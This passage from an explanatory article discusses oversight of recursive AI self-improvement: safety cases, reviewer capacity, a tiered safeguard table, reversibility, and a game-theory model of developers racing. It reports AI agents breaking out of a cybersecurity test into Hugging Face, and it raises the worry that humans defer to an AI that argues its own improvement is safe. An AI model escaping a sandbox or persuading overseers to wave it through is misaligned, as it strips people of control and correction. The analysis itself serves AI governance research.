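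Laboratories have started to ask for more before a training run, not only before a release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, and that its new monitoring added about 20% computing overhead.

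In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described that as a goal to work towards, because new abilities make AI models hard to analyse so rigorously. The proposal would require a justification before the trial itself, which makes sense if a sandbox may not contain the system in training.

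It is less clear whether people can do this reviewing well. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, OpenAI's research organisation uses the equivalent of 3.1 days of agents' work for each day a human researcher works. A researcher who checked all of it would have to review about three days' work every day. Finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop is still a goal in OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*.

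Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, raises a different concern, that people may stop understanding a process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a simple program on a familiar question, reviewers will find it harder to overrule a superhuman AI on the safety of an even more capable one.

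Proof could help reviewers, who would have to judge only a short theorem and its assumptions. Developers could also measure how careful their reviewers are by mixing changes with known faults into the queue and counting how many they approve. Neither would help much with a system whose plans people can't understand at all. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Some such limit may be necessary for human approval to mean anything.

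### When to ask for more

At an October 2026 event organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, Conitzer's working group had to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement would make sense. One person dropped out because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others suggested many conditions, from fixing cybersecurity weaknesses to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity.

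Conitzer thinks they disagreed because they were imagining different futures. In one, AI is much better at what it does now but still works mainly through computers. In another, it also runs factories and robots, but people can follow its reasoning. In a third, it thinks in terms that people can't grasp. Better cybersecurity would be a sensible condition in the first future but would help little in the third.

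The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. The institute, a nonprofit that works on emerging security threats, expects recursive self-improvement to emerge gradually, through improvements to models, tools and the programs that connect them, so it is risky to rely on a threshold based on one dramatic advance. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first part of the institute's series, Jackson looks for thresholds in how developers set up a system. She asks what separates true recursive self-improvement from routine development, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

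A more detailed proposal, in Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点，风险与监管方案引发讨论* (2026), raises the requirements as AI takes over more of the work.

| Level | What the AI does | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises something automatically for a fixed goal | Isolate it and keep logs |
| 3 | Forms its own hypotheses and changes structures | Limit its resources and permissions, and have outsiders test it |
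| 4 | Does most of the research and development | Get a special licence and accept continuous audits |
| 5 | Improves itself recursively with no essential human role | In principle, never develop it unsupervised; submit every experiment to joint international assessment |

People would also have to approve every major change before deployment, and no single system could control the whole loop. On this scale, Claude's work speeding up training code would be level 2, and the Darwin Gödel Machine would probably be level 3.

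A system's autonomy only partly determines how dangerous it is. A level 2 program that adjusts a hospital's drug orders could do more harm than a level 3 agent in a sandbox. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* bases its safeguards more on how widely a model is deployed. The company contains models in sandboxes during research, tests their alignment before internal use and then monitors them closely, and adds protection against misuse at scale for outside users.

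Neither scheme separately tests whether a change can be undone, though this can matter as much as reach. A company can withdraw a faulty model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one whose weights it has published. An edit to a coding agent might need only a promising test score if the agent runs in a sandbox, but a proof about access limits and a reviewer's approval if the agent can move customers' money.

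Competition can weaken any of these requirements. Conitzer models two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting is worth 1 to the developer who does it, but each start causes expected damage of r to both. Starting therefore changes a developer's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r.

- If r is below 0.5, both start and both are better off.
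- If r is between 0.5 and 1, both start, although both would be better off if neither did. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma.
- If r is above 1, neither has a reason to start.

The last result changes if the risks don't add together, for example because such a process would either always end in disaster or never would. With r = 1.5, each developer gets 0 if neither starts. But if one starts, the other gets −1.5 by holding back and −0.5 by joining in, so it joins. The review boards at both companies could approve their projects if each board asked only whether its own company's project would add to the danger. Conitzer argues that the developers should be able to coordinate on not starting, and that a clear red line would give them a definite decision to coordinate on.
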